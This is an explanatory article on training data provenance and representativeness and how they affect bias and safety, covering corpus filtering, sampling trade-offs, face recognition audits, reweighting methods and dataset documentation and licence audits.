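# Training data provenance and representativeness, and their effects on bias and safety

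## What do provenance and representativeness mean for training data?

Training data is the collection of examples from which a machine learning system learns. It may be labelled photographs, records of past loan applications, or trillions of words of text. Engineers program little of the system's behaviour by hand, so faults in the examples tend to cause faults in its behaviour. Two properties of the examples matter most for bias and safety. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who held it, on what terms, and how it changed along the way. Representativeness is how well a dataset matches or covers a population or set of situations, which must be specified before representativeness can be judged.

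### From a web page to a pretraining corpus

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn from a very large body of text called a pretraining corpus. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that major developers keep the origins of this text secret. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller public account, describing a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with its data and code.

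Suppose a clinic in Nigeria publishes a page, in English, about treating burns at home. For the page to enter a corpus, it has to be found by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it reaches. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Its August 2026 crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts over two weeks, according to Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, stress that such an archive is not a random sample of the internet. The crawls grew out of a crowdsourced list of addresses from 2008, and they favour wikis, news sites and blogs, mostly in English. A clinic's page with few links pointing to it is presumably less likely to be collected than an encyclopedia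 article.

The Olmo team began with 104 of these crawls, or 252.6 billion documents. Software first extracted the readable text from each page's code. This step can lose details such as the publication date, which four widely used pipelines do not extract, according to a comparison in *CORTEX* (2026). The team then applied filters, the rules and classifiers that determine which documents stay. These removed pages with blocklisted addresses, documents of extreme length, and pages full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases.

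The team then ran a language detector on each remaining page and kept only the pages it labeled English. The clinic's page is in English and should pass, but detectors make mistakes on web text. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a set of test passages in 109 languages, was created in response to this problem. One of its examples is an English reference to an article on how Nigeria's 36 states got their names, which an existing detector labeled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. Another is a French list of hotel-rating headings, which was labeled as Maltese. After all the filters, 38.8 billion Olmo documents remained, about 15% of the original number.

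Deduplication removed three quarters of those pages. The team first removed exact copies, then kept only the most recently crawled version of pages that were nearly identical. If a health portal had reprinted the clinic's advice under its own header, the team might have kept the portal's copy, and the corpus would then contain the advice without naming the clinic.

The team sorted the remaining 9.7 billion documents into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality. They trained the quality classifier using chatbot instructions, conversations and a set of long explanatory answers as examples of good text. To choose the proportions, they trained many very small models on different mixes and used the models' scores to predict which mix would do best on a set of tests. The chosen mix gave far more weight to science, mathematics and software than those subjects have on the web. The team dropped low-tier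 pages and included high-tier pages up to seven times. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% of them from web pages. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed, or one for every eighty at the start. Filtering caused most of the loss, and it can remove the writing of whole communities along with the spam.

Developers then shape the model's behaviour with fine-tuning data, a much smaller set of examples or human judgements. Some of it pairs an instruction with a good answer, and some records which of two answers a person preferred. The people who make these judgements can be few or unusual. Ziems and colleagues report that 28 annotators produced a safety dataset at Peking University, and that the volunteers behind OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations, were 89.1% male with a median age of 26. Other examples come from another model. Stanford's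 Alpaca model, for instance, learned from instructions that GPT-3.5 had generated. Image and tabular systems also depend on labels, such as whether a photograph shows a melanoma or whether a borrower defaulted. Who assigned the label and what rule they followed are as much a part of the data's provenance as the source of the photograph.

### True records, complete records and tampered data

Hohensinner and colleagues use "provenance" only for the origin of data and call the history of its changes "lineage". Ziems and colleagues use "provenance" for both. The wider sense is more useful for bias and safety, because a clinic's page could come from a reliable source and still be damaged at every later step.

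A dataset's provenance record should also include its terms of use, which affect what developers train on. The Olmo team found that an existing mathematics dataset improved its models, but the dataset was generated with Meta's Llama models and carried extra licence restrictions. The team made its own version by using the same prompt with Qwen3 instead. The two datasets serve nearly the same purpose and differ mainly in provenance.

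A provenance record can be accurate without showing who or what wrote the text. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a model built for Tamil, at first relied on reviews of how each dataset had been made. For its new corpus, it replaced them with a single rule that admitted any dataset carried under an open licence by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, however the publisher had obtained or generated the text. An entry reading "open licence, Hugging Face" would be accurate for every such dataset but would not show whether people or machines wrote the Tamil. This matters because translated text had made the model's predecessor worse, though the project did track machine translation separately and cap it. The Brazilian project *Manacá-1B* (2026) stores every cleaned portion of its corpus with a source, a language tag for each document and a quality score, so an outsider can check that the corpus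 is about 73% general web text, 24% legal documents and 3% encyclopedia. However, a source label that names a web collection does not identify who wrote a given page in it.

Data has integrity when it matches its record and nobody has tampered with or corrupted it. Data poisoning is a deliberate breach of integrity, in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. If the misbehaviour appears only when the input contains a particular signal, it is a backdoor. Contamination happens when wrong, machine-made or otherwise unsuitable material enters the data unintentionally. (Engineers also use "decontamination" more narrowly to mean keeping test questions out of the training set, and *Olmo 3* uses the word in this sense.) Good records do not guarantee integrity, because an attacker can publish a poisoned page on a real site and a crawler will still log its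 address and date correctly.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Statisticians have long disagreed about what "representative" means. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the disagreement to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed studying part of a population as an "approximate miniature" of the whole. Some colleagues thought the idea was dangerous. In 1934, Jerzy Neyman applied the term to the sampling method instead of the sample, so a lopsided sample could still come from a representative method. By 1980, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller had catalogued six uses of the term, including one that merely asserts that the data is good. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) still finds no consensus on a formal definition.

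Training data can be representative in three main ways. It can be proportional, with each group having the same share as in the population. It can hold equal numbers from each group. Or it can have coverage, meaning enough examples of each group or situation for the model to work there, whatever its share of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, show that proportionality and coverage conflict. Deliberately gathering rare cases distorts the averages that a proportional sample gets right.

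In an invented example, 90% of a city's pedestrians walk and 10% use wheelchairs. To train a car to detect pedestrians, an engineer collects 100 photographs in daylight, without selecting who appears in them. The resulting set A, shown below, matches the city's proportions of walkers and wheelchair users, so the two groups are far from equal in size. It contains no night scenes, although the car will drive at night. Sets B and C are two attempts to improve on it.

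| Set | Walking, day | Wheelchair, day | Walking, night | Wheelchair, night | Proportional | Equal | Covers night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | no |
| C | 40 | 20 | 25 | 15 | no | no | yes, if 15 is enough |

Only a test of the trained model, not a diversity score, can show whether 15 photographs are enough. One diversity measure that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard discuss is Shannon entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of group i. With natural logarithms, it is 0.33 for set A and 0.69 for set B, the highest value possible with two groups. Set B has no photographs taken after dark, but this doesn't lower its score because nobody made lighting a category.

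Adding categories helps only up to a point, because many combinations of them soon have no examples. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) counted the pairings of class and visual trait in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, and found no training examples for 53.9% of them. Some of those gaps must be harmless, since many species never have a given trait. Someone who knows birds has to judge which gaps matter.

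The proportional meaning has a different weakness, because nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown (*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, 2021). The choice of population matters just as much. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2026), writes that the archive should be representative of the open web, which is a clear target but a different one from humanity. As Ziems and colleagues note, a small, active minority writes most of the web, and people in rich, Western, educated societies are over-represented in it. They cite a multilingual corpus, mC4, which has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. A perfectly representative sample of the web would reproduce much of that imbalance.

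### Coverage of behaviour

People who build safety-critical systems seem to use the coverage meaning of representativeness, at least in the one recent study that asked them. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026 for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. The interviewees judged representativeness by whether the data covers the situations in which a system must behave safely. Nine of the 16 worked in automotive or other safety-critical AI, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so the study is good evidence of how such engineers reason but weak evidence of how common the view is.

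A product owner who analyses data from vehicle fleets explained that the device that records a crash sits inside the vehicle, and the most violent crashes destroy it. A team can study 10,000 crashes, believe it understands crashes, and then find that it lacks the worst tenth, which this person estimated account for 95% of the fatal accidents. The surviving records are all genuine, so the data has integrity, and there are plenty of them, but collecting more with the same equipment would leave the same gap. Engineers also cannot give the missing crashes more weight in training, because they have no examples of them.

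Such a gap has to be filled with data from outside the recorder. The same interviewee used artificial scenarios for cases that are hard to observe. Another warned that synthetic examples made from a few real ones cluster around those few, so the dataset grows but still has few real observations near the boundary between classes. A third described an imbalance between regions in the training data that showed up as a directional bias in how a car drove. By then, the cause was much harder to trace.

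### Kinds of harm

Allocative harm means that some people get worse service or worse decisions than others. Ziems and colleagues cite models that recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects, and automated exam scoring that works less well for students whose backgrounds are missing from the training data. They list poorer service separately, as "quality-of-service" harm, but note that it can contribute to unequal pay and opportunity. Representational harm means that a system portrays a group in a demeaning way or erases it. For instance, models playing a person from an under-represented group tend to produce caricatures.

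Safety failures are distinct from bias. A chatbot that helps someone build a weapon endangers people regardless of their group, as does a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals. Some failures are both unsafe and unfair, such as a self-driving car that fails to detect wheelchair users at night. Bias and safety problems still need different remedies. Adding examples of a neglected group may well improve the service it gets, but adding text about that group may also bring in more slurs. A model that helps with weapons may have been trained on too much material about them.

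### Rare or corrupted

One of the automotive engineers in the interviews had far too many labelled driving sequences to check by hand. The team trained a first model, ran it over all the data, and looked for sequences with unusually high loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the label. The engineer said that high loss means the label is wrong, and the team reworks those sequences before the next round. Gopinath and colleagues object that this is circular, because the checking model learned from labels of the same kind and so misses any defect it never learned to recognise.

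The method can also flag correct labels, because an unusual scene produces high loss even when its label is right. In a dataset that is nearly all walkers at noon, a wheelchair user at night would stand out much as a labelling mistake does. People on that team rework the flagged sequences, so someone may notice that the label was correct. Nobody reads 252.6 billion web documents, so an unusual one is usually removed without review.

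Any method that judges an example by how much it differs from the rest can therefore confuse rare data with corrupted data. The central question is when protecting the integrity of data works against covering people fairly, and when one helps the other. Provenance is relevant to both parts of this question, because a reliable record that the burns page came from a working clinic is evidence in the page's favour, even if a filter flags its English as odd.

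## How does the make-up of a dataset lead to unequal errors?

Engineers usually train a model by adjusting it until its average loss on the training examples is as low as possible. That average is a sum over groups, in which each group's loss counts in proportion to the group's share:

R = Σ γᵢ Rᵢ

The overall loss R is the average of the group losses Rᵢ, each weighted by that group's share of the data, γᵢ. Suppose two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, and an adjustment lowers the large group's loss by 0.01 and raises the small group's by 0.08. The overall loss changes by −0.009 + 0.008 = −0.001. Training therefore keeps the adjustment, even though the small group's loss rises by eight times as much as the large group's falls.

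Conflicts like this arise when one model cannot fit both groups well. A large neural network often can, but it may still be less accurate for the small group because the training data contains too few examples of that group.

### What an extra example is worth

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's loss as the sum of three parts:

Rᵢ ≈ σᵢ²/nᵢ^p + τᵢ²/n^q + δᵢ

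The nᵢ term shrinks as the dataset gains examples from group i. The n term shrinks as the whole dataset grows, because much of what a model needs to learn is common to all groups. The remaining term, δᵢ, stays the same however much data is added. The constants σᵢ and τᵢ set how much each kind of data matters, and p and q set how quickly the benefit of adding more diminishes. If group membership has no bearing on the task, σᵢ is zero and data from any group helps equally. If engineers train a separate model for each group, τᵢ is zero and only the group's own data helps.

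In this example, the budget is 10,000 samples and the population is split 90% to 10% between two groups. Each group's reducible error is one over the square root of its sample size, and the other two parts of the error are ignored.

| Sampling | Large group, samples | Small group, samples | Large group, error | Small group, error | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.0105 | 0.0316 | 0.0126 |
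| Lowest average | 8,123 | 1,877 | 0.0111 | 0.0231 | 0.0123 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.0141 | 0.0141 | 0.0141 |

Equal sampling cuts the small group's error by 55% and raises the large group's by 34%. If these errors are mistake rates, then in a population of a million the small group suffers about 1,750 fewer mistakes and the large group about 3,240 more. Whether that is a good trade depends on how a mistake affects people, which the formula does not include.

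The middle row uses a result from Rolf and colleagues. They prove that when groups differ only in size, average error is lowest when each group's share of the samples is proportional to γᵢ^(1/(p+1)). Here p is one half, so the small group should get about 19% of the samples, nearly twice its share of the population. This is because the small group's thousandth example reduces average error more than the large group's nine-thousandth does. So proportional sampling isn't the best choice even when the only goal is to minimize average error.

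The trade-off also depends on the fixed budget. An engineer who could add 8,000 examples of the small group would reduce its error to 0.0105 without removing any examples of the large group.

Real data follows the model loosely. Rolf and colleagues varied the split between two groups in five datasets while holding the total fixed. In one dataset, the groups were photographs of animals and photographs of vehicles, and a model had to tell whether the subject travels by air or land. Overall loss rose sharply once animals fell below a tenth of the training set. Across the middle range of splits, overall loss barely changed in any of the five datasets, but each group's loss could change a good deal. A developer who looks only at overall loss would therefore see no reason to choose one of those splits over another.

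They also used a small pilot sample of book reviews to choose the split for a larger collection. The chosen splits lowered the worse-off genre's loss, on average, without raising the overall loss. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. The fitted exponents also differed between groups, whereas the 19% calculation assumes they are the same. The conclusion that small groups often deserve more than their proportional share is therefore safer than any exact figure.

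### Gender Shades

The sum at the start of this section also shows how a test can miss a gap. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial systems that predicted a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers first found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another. They then built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which they chose for the range of skin tones and the high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped the types into lighter and darker.

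The systems misclassified these shares of each group in April and May 2017:

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new test set but only 4.4% of IJB-A, an older set in which lighter-skinned men made up 59.4%. If Microsoft's error rates for the four groups had been the same on IJB-A, the different mix of people alone would have lowered its overall error rate from 6.3% to about 2.2%.

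Photographs from some of the African parliaments varied more in pose and lighting, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin tones. There Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on anyone else. Skin tone doesn't fully explain the gap either, since Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men. The researchers suggest that facial shape, or ways of presenting as a woman that were scarce in the training data, may have contributed.

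None of the companies disclosed its training data, so the audit could not show that the data caused the gap. Raji and Buolamwini got better evidence when they repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The difference in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Error on lighter-skinned men did not rise for any of the three. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women. A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that these results show the companies could reduce the bias, but do not prove that the audit caused them to act.

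Rolf and colleagues attribute the gains to data that companies collected for the groups they had served badly. This would fit the worked example, where adding examples for a small group did not worsen results for the large one. But the new versions may also have changed in other ways, and outsiders cannot separate the effects.

### Face recognition since then

A face recognition system converts each photograph to a set of numbers, scores how similar two sets are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. If it was trained on few faces from some group, it may not learn to tell the group's members apart, and may give two strangers from that group a high score. In an extreme example from the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a system whose training set included only one Black person would probably learn to associate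 dark skin with that individual. Since operators normally apply the same threshold to everyone, a group with inflated scores gets more false matches.

Searching a large database multiplies false matches. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from NIST, the US standards institute that tests these systems, describes a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. In this example, two different women match by mistake once in 100,000 comparisons, and two different men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who is not in the database produces about 0.2 false matches, and a search for a man who is not in it produces about 0.008. The search for a woman produces 25 times as many false matches, although women make up only a fifth of the database.

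NIST's real results show the same kind of imbalance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the ten best systems as of March 2025 falsely matched West Africans an average of about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans, and women about 4.6 times as often as men. Missed matches, where a system fails to connect two photographs of one person, varied much less between groups. They depend more on picture quality, such as whether photographs of dark skin are under-exposed.

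The factor of 23 needs careful interpretation because systems are now so accurate that a large ratio can separate two small error rates. The difference matters little for unlocking a phone, but it matters more when police search a large database with a blurred image. The Federation counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people, and careless police work contributed to many of them. The ratio may also partly reflect errors in the test data. If officials in one country file more visa photographs under the wrong name, more correct matches will be counted as false ones, which raises that country's measured error rate. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the Federation that the company sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups in practice.

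How much of the remaining gap comes from training data is disputed. NIST blames training sets that lack diversity, along with training methods that do nothing to equalise false matches. An older comparison supports the point about data, since Western systems did better on white faces and East Asian systems did better on East Asian faces. But the Federation also cites experiments in which balanced data failed to equalise accuracy between races or between men and women, and some in which less balanced data gave fairer results. Images of different groups can also differ in ways other than number. BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of images for four racial categories, but the Asian and Indian faces take up more of the frame.

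Some vendors have narrowed their ratios within two or three years, while others have seen them widen as overall accuracy improved. Accuracy and fairness can be compatible, since NIST (2019) found that the most equitable systems for searching databases were also among the most accurate. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that gaps between groups were shrinking in the newest versions of software that estimates age from a face.

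Public face datasets remain skewed towards lighter skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to sort the faces in several popular datasets by the ten-point Monk skin tone scale, and found that none had a substantial share of the five darkest tones, even those built for testing fairness. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) found that only about 2% of the faces in AffectNet, a collection of facial expressions, had dark skin. In a model that used this data, the rate of correctly detected expressions differed by up to 0.11 between skin-tone groups. *TrustSkin* also compared two ways of calculating skin tone from a photograph and concluded that the more common one may overlook gaps that affect darker-skinned people. Sony's FHIBE, a set of face and body images collected with consent, is one attempt at a better test.

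### When balance makes no difference

If having a small share of the data always gave a group a high error rate, balancing the groups would always help. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does on coloured digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. For each way of splitting the data into two groups, they fine-tuned a model on eleven sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

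The results varied widely. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none of them. The usual explanations did not predict which splits would matter. A larger share of the data often did not help groups that were scarce in the earlier training, and it did not help some of the groups for which the model performed worst.

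Alloula and colleagues propose that the balance of groups in the training data matters when the model represents those groups differently internally. Among examples with the same correct label, they compare the numbers a model computes just before its final decision for two groups. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, and two models differ only in a final layer trained on data with different proportions of the groups, then a group's accuracy differs between the models by at most 2ε plus the difference in overall accuracy.

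Sorting coloured digits into odd and even illustrates the idea. Colour is irrelevant to the task, so the model represents red and green digits similarly, and their shares of the training set hardly matter. The digit itself is relevant, and accuracy on digits under five fell sharply when the training set left them out. However, the distance between low and high digits was only 0.17, and the guarantee is loose because even that distance would permit a change of 34 percentage points. Most of the support for the idea therefore comes from the correlation between distance and sensitivity, which the researchers found in every dataset. In the terms of the scaling model, groups that a model represents similarly probably have a small σᵢ, so data from any group helps them.

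They then fine-tuned two large radiology models, each pretrained on more than a million images. Balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by X-ray angle or procedure type raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore do better to collect images from missing X-ray angles than to balance its data by gender.

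This null result has limits. The tasks had only two possible answers, and the racial categories were as coarse as white and non-white, which could hide a group that does need more data. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse the finding to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups. They did not test a general-purpose language model, and they leave the balance of languages and subjects in such models to future work. A model trained on 600,000 tokens of Javanese is in a different position from one trained on a million chest X-rays, and more Javanese would probably make a difference to it.

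### Making a small group count for more

An engineer who cannot collect more examples can change how much the existing ones count. In reweighting, the engineer chooses a target share for each group, divides it by the group's actual share of the dataset, and multiplies the training loss on every example from that group by the result. For a dataset split 90% to 10% and a target of equal shares, the weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each example from the small group then counts nine times as much as one from the large group.

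Giving 1,000 people a weight of 5 each provides less information than sampling 5,000 people. Under the standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the weighted set of 10,000 estimates the balanced average loss with about as much noise as 3,600 examples drawn equally from both groups. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that a suitable choice of which examples to collect estimates the same weighted loss with less noise than a poor choice corrected by weights. Repeating the small group's examples has a similar weakness. Olga Russakovsky, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Communications of the ACM that this kind of oversampling was not very effective.

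Worst-group training, or group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), leaves the weights to be worked out during training. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. The usual procedure for neural networks comes from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*:

1. Give every group the same weight, with the weights adding up to one.
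2. Measure the model's current average loss on each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e raised to the power of its loss times a step size, then rescale the weights so that they again add up to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, and go back to step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and the step size is 1. After one round, their weights move from 0.5 each to 0.40 and 0.60. The group with the higher loss keeps gaining weight until its loss falls to the other group's or the model can't reduce it any further.

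In tests by Rolf and colleagues, group DRO reduced losses for individual groups more than reweighting did on both image tasks, and sometimes lowered the overall loss as well. Reweighting had little effect on two of the three other datasets and made predictions worse on the book reviews. Both methods helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training set and helped less as the groups became more balanced, so they are mainly a partial substitute for better data.

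Both methods also require information about which group each example belongs to, which many datasets do not record. If a group's loss stays high because the task is harder for that group or many of its labels are wrong, group DRO keeps shifting weight onto examples from which the model can learn little. The extra weight would also increase the influence of any examples that an attacker had planted in a small group.

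### When the target is wrong

Errors can also be unequal because the labels don't record what the developer wants to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Less money went to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. At the score where the software automatically selected patients, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

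Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care, but one can get only $8,000 of it. A perfect predictor of cost would rank that patient lower. Adding a million more Black patients to the training data would make the model better at predicting the $8,000 cost. An ordinary test would not reveal the fault, because the test labels also record cost. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with separate measures of health, and showed that predicting a different target could greatly reduce the bias.

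A label can also mean different things for different groups. In medical records, "no melanoma diagnosed" is good evidence of health for someone who sees a dermatologist every year, but for someone who has never seen one, it may only mean that nobody looked. A model that treats the two records alike will learn that people with poor access to doctors rarely get melanoma, and more such records will make it more confident. Annotators also label groups differently. The article in Communications of the ACM describes how they may label a woman in a lab coat as a nurse more often than as a doctor or chemist. Adding more photographs of women in lab coats, labelled by the same people, would repeat the mistake.

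The article also describes how a model can learn to predict the answer from the origin of the data. Images of tuberculosis often come from poorer countries, where older machines leave recognisable traces, and models learn to link those traces with the disease. A model could then wrongly diagnose tuberculosis in a healthy patient scanned on an old machine. Recording which machine took each image helps, because developers can then compare sick and healthy patients scanned on the same machine.

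### Whose preferences a chatbot learns

For a chatbot, the target is often a person's opinion of which of two answers is better. The raters are then the population in the formula, and each group's share of the raters determines how much its preferences count. Ten times as many judgements from the 28 annotators behind the Peking University safety dataset, or from the mostly male volunteers behind OpenAssistant, would have given a more precise estimate of what those people like, but would not have made the datasets represent anyone else.

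*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models, with the people's ratings of the replies. It links each rating to a profile of the rater and includes samples designed to match the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. People differed in the topics they raised and the models they preferred, so the choice of raters affected which model ranked highest.

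Even a varied pool of raters may be given similar answers to compare. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If both answers reflect the same values, a rater with different values cannot express them by choosing between the two. The researchers therefore had a model generate deliberately different answers for people to compare.

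Even with good recruitment and varied answers, a developer still has to decide what to do when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of a population prefers blunt medical advice and 30% prefers a gentler tone. If the developer pools ratings from a perfectly proportional sample and trains one model to give the answer most raters prefer, the chatbot will be blunt with everyone.

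## How is the origin of training data recorded and checked?

A hospital needs a record of which X-ray machine took each image to compare patients scanned on the same machine. Similarly, a developer needs a record of who the raters were to tell whose preferences a chatbot learned. Most such records are statements by the people who made the dataset, so readers have to take them on trust. Outside audits, digital fingerprints and cryptographic proofs require less trust, but people can use them to check only narrower claims.

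### What the makers write down

Timnit Gebru and others proposed the datasheet, a standard set of questions that a dataset's makers answer in prose. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the datasheet's headings as motivation, composition, collection process, processing, uses, maintenance and distribution. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed a similar document, the data statement, for language data. It describes the variety of language, the demographics of speakers and annotators, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the reasons for choosing the texts. A data statement for OpenAssistant, for example, would include under annotator demographics that its volunteers were mostly men.

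People have to read these documents one at a time, which is hard for a developer who combines hundreds of datasets. *Croissant* (2024) introduced a format that software can read as well. *Croissant Baker* (2026) divides a Croissant record into a general description, a list of files, the structure of the data in them, and details for machine learning, such as which examples are for testing. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026), the engineering consortium behind the format, added fields for the data's history and for terms of consent and licensing. ODI, the Open Data Institute, describes an optional extension for sampling decisions and known limitations. A simplified entry for an invented dataset that includes the Nigerian clinic's page might look like this:

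| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Name | Clinic advice pages, version 2 |
| Description | Creator | A university library |
| Description | Licence | Free reuse with attribution |
| Files | Format | One table, 48 MB |
| Structure | Columns | Page text (text), address (link), date collected (date) |
| Machine learning | Split | 9,000 pages for training, 1,000 for testing |
| History | Derived from | Common Crawl, August 2026, minus near-duplicates |
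| Responsible AI | Sampling | English pages only |
| Responsible AI | Limitations | Few pages from rural clinics |

Software can check parts of this entry by opening the file, counting the pages and confirming that the date column holds dates. It can't confirm that the clinics agreed to the licence or that few of them are rural. The last two rows are also easy to leave blank. *Croissant Baker* presents a tool that generates records for biomedical and other datasets that their owners cannot upload, but it includes the responsible-AI fields only if the user supplies them.

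More than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face have Croissant records, according to ODI. This count does not distinguish records that mention sampling or limitations from those that don't. Human raters in the original evaluation found the records readable and complete, but this does not show that the records are accurate.

### Checking the labels

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, tested how reliable such records are. For its 2023 audit, Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections widely used for fine-tuning. They gathered every licence attached to each dataset in its paper or on GitHub, Hugging Face or Papers with Code. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code, and recorded the strictest conditions if there were several. They also read about 500 papers to find out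 where the text came from.

The next table compares their findings with the labels on Hugging Face. Each number is a count of datasets.

| Licence the auditors found | Labelled for commercial use | No label | Labelled non-commercial or academic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 | 677 | 3 | 856 |
| None | 164 | 395 | 11 | 570 |
| Non-commercial or academic only | 122 | 217 | 93 | 432 |
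| Total | 462 | 1,289 | 107 | 1,858 |

About two thirds of the datasets' licence labels differ from what the auditors found, but about three quarters of these mismatches are missing labels rather than wrong ones. More worryingly, of the 462 datasets labelled as open to commercial use, the auditors confirmed only 176. They found restrictions on 122 and no licence for the other 164. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

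The audit established what dataset authors had declared, but they did not always have the right to declare it. A team that copies text from a website and attaches a free licence may not own the text. The results also depend on the auditors' disputed choice to treat OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms may not bind people who obtained the output from somebody else.

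Commercial developers who respect dataset licences have a less varied set of tasks to train on. Datasets licensed only for non-commercial use covered 3.4 tasks on average, compared with 1.7 for those licensed for commercial use, perhaps because 45.5% of the non-commercial datasets were machine-generated, against 12.8% of the commercial ones. However, the commercial datasets were slightly more varied in language.

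The auditors also scored how well the datasets cover the languages of each country:

Sₖ = Σₗ pₖₗ nₗ

Here pₖₗ is the share of people in country k who speak language l, and nₗ is the number of datasets that contain the language. English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest, while much of Asia, Africa and South America scored low. Even a middling score can be misleading, because nearly all of it may come from a minority who speak English. If 1,000 datasets contain English and ten contain Hausa, a country where 20% of people speak English and 60% speak Hausa scores 200 + 6 = 206.

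Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, extended the audit to 3,916 datasets. They also went one step further back, to the terms of the websites and models that had supplied the data:

| Type of data | Share under a non-commercial licence | Share with a restriction at its source |
|---|---|---|
| Text, by tokens | 21% | 99.8% |
| Speech, by hours | 26% | 78% |
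| Video, by hours | 33% | 99% |

Restrictions on text often came from the terms of the commercial models that had generated it. Restrictions on speech and video often came from websites, especially YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site. Whether all these terms are enforceable is an open legal question. The text figures cover fine-tuning data, so they may not hold for pretraining corpora.

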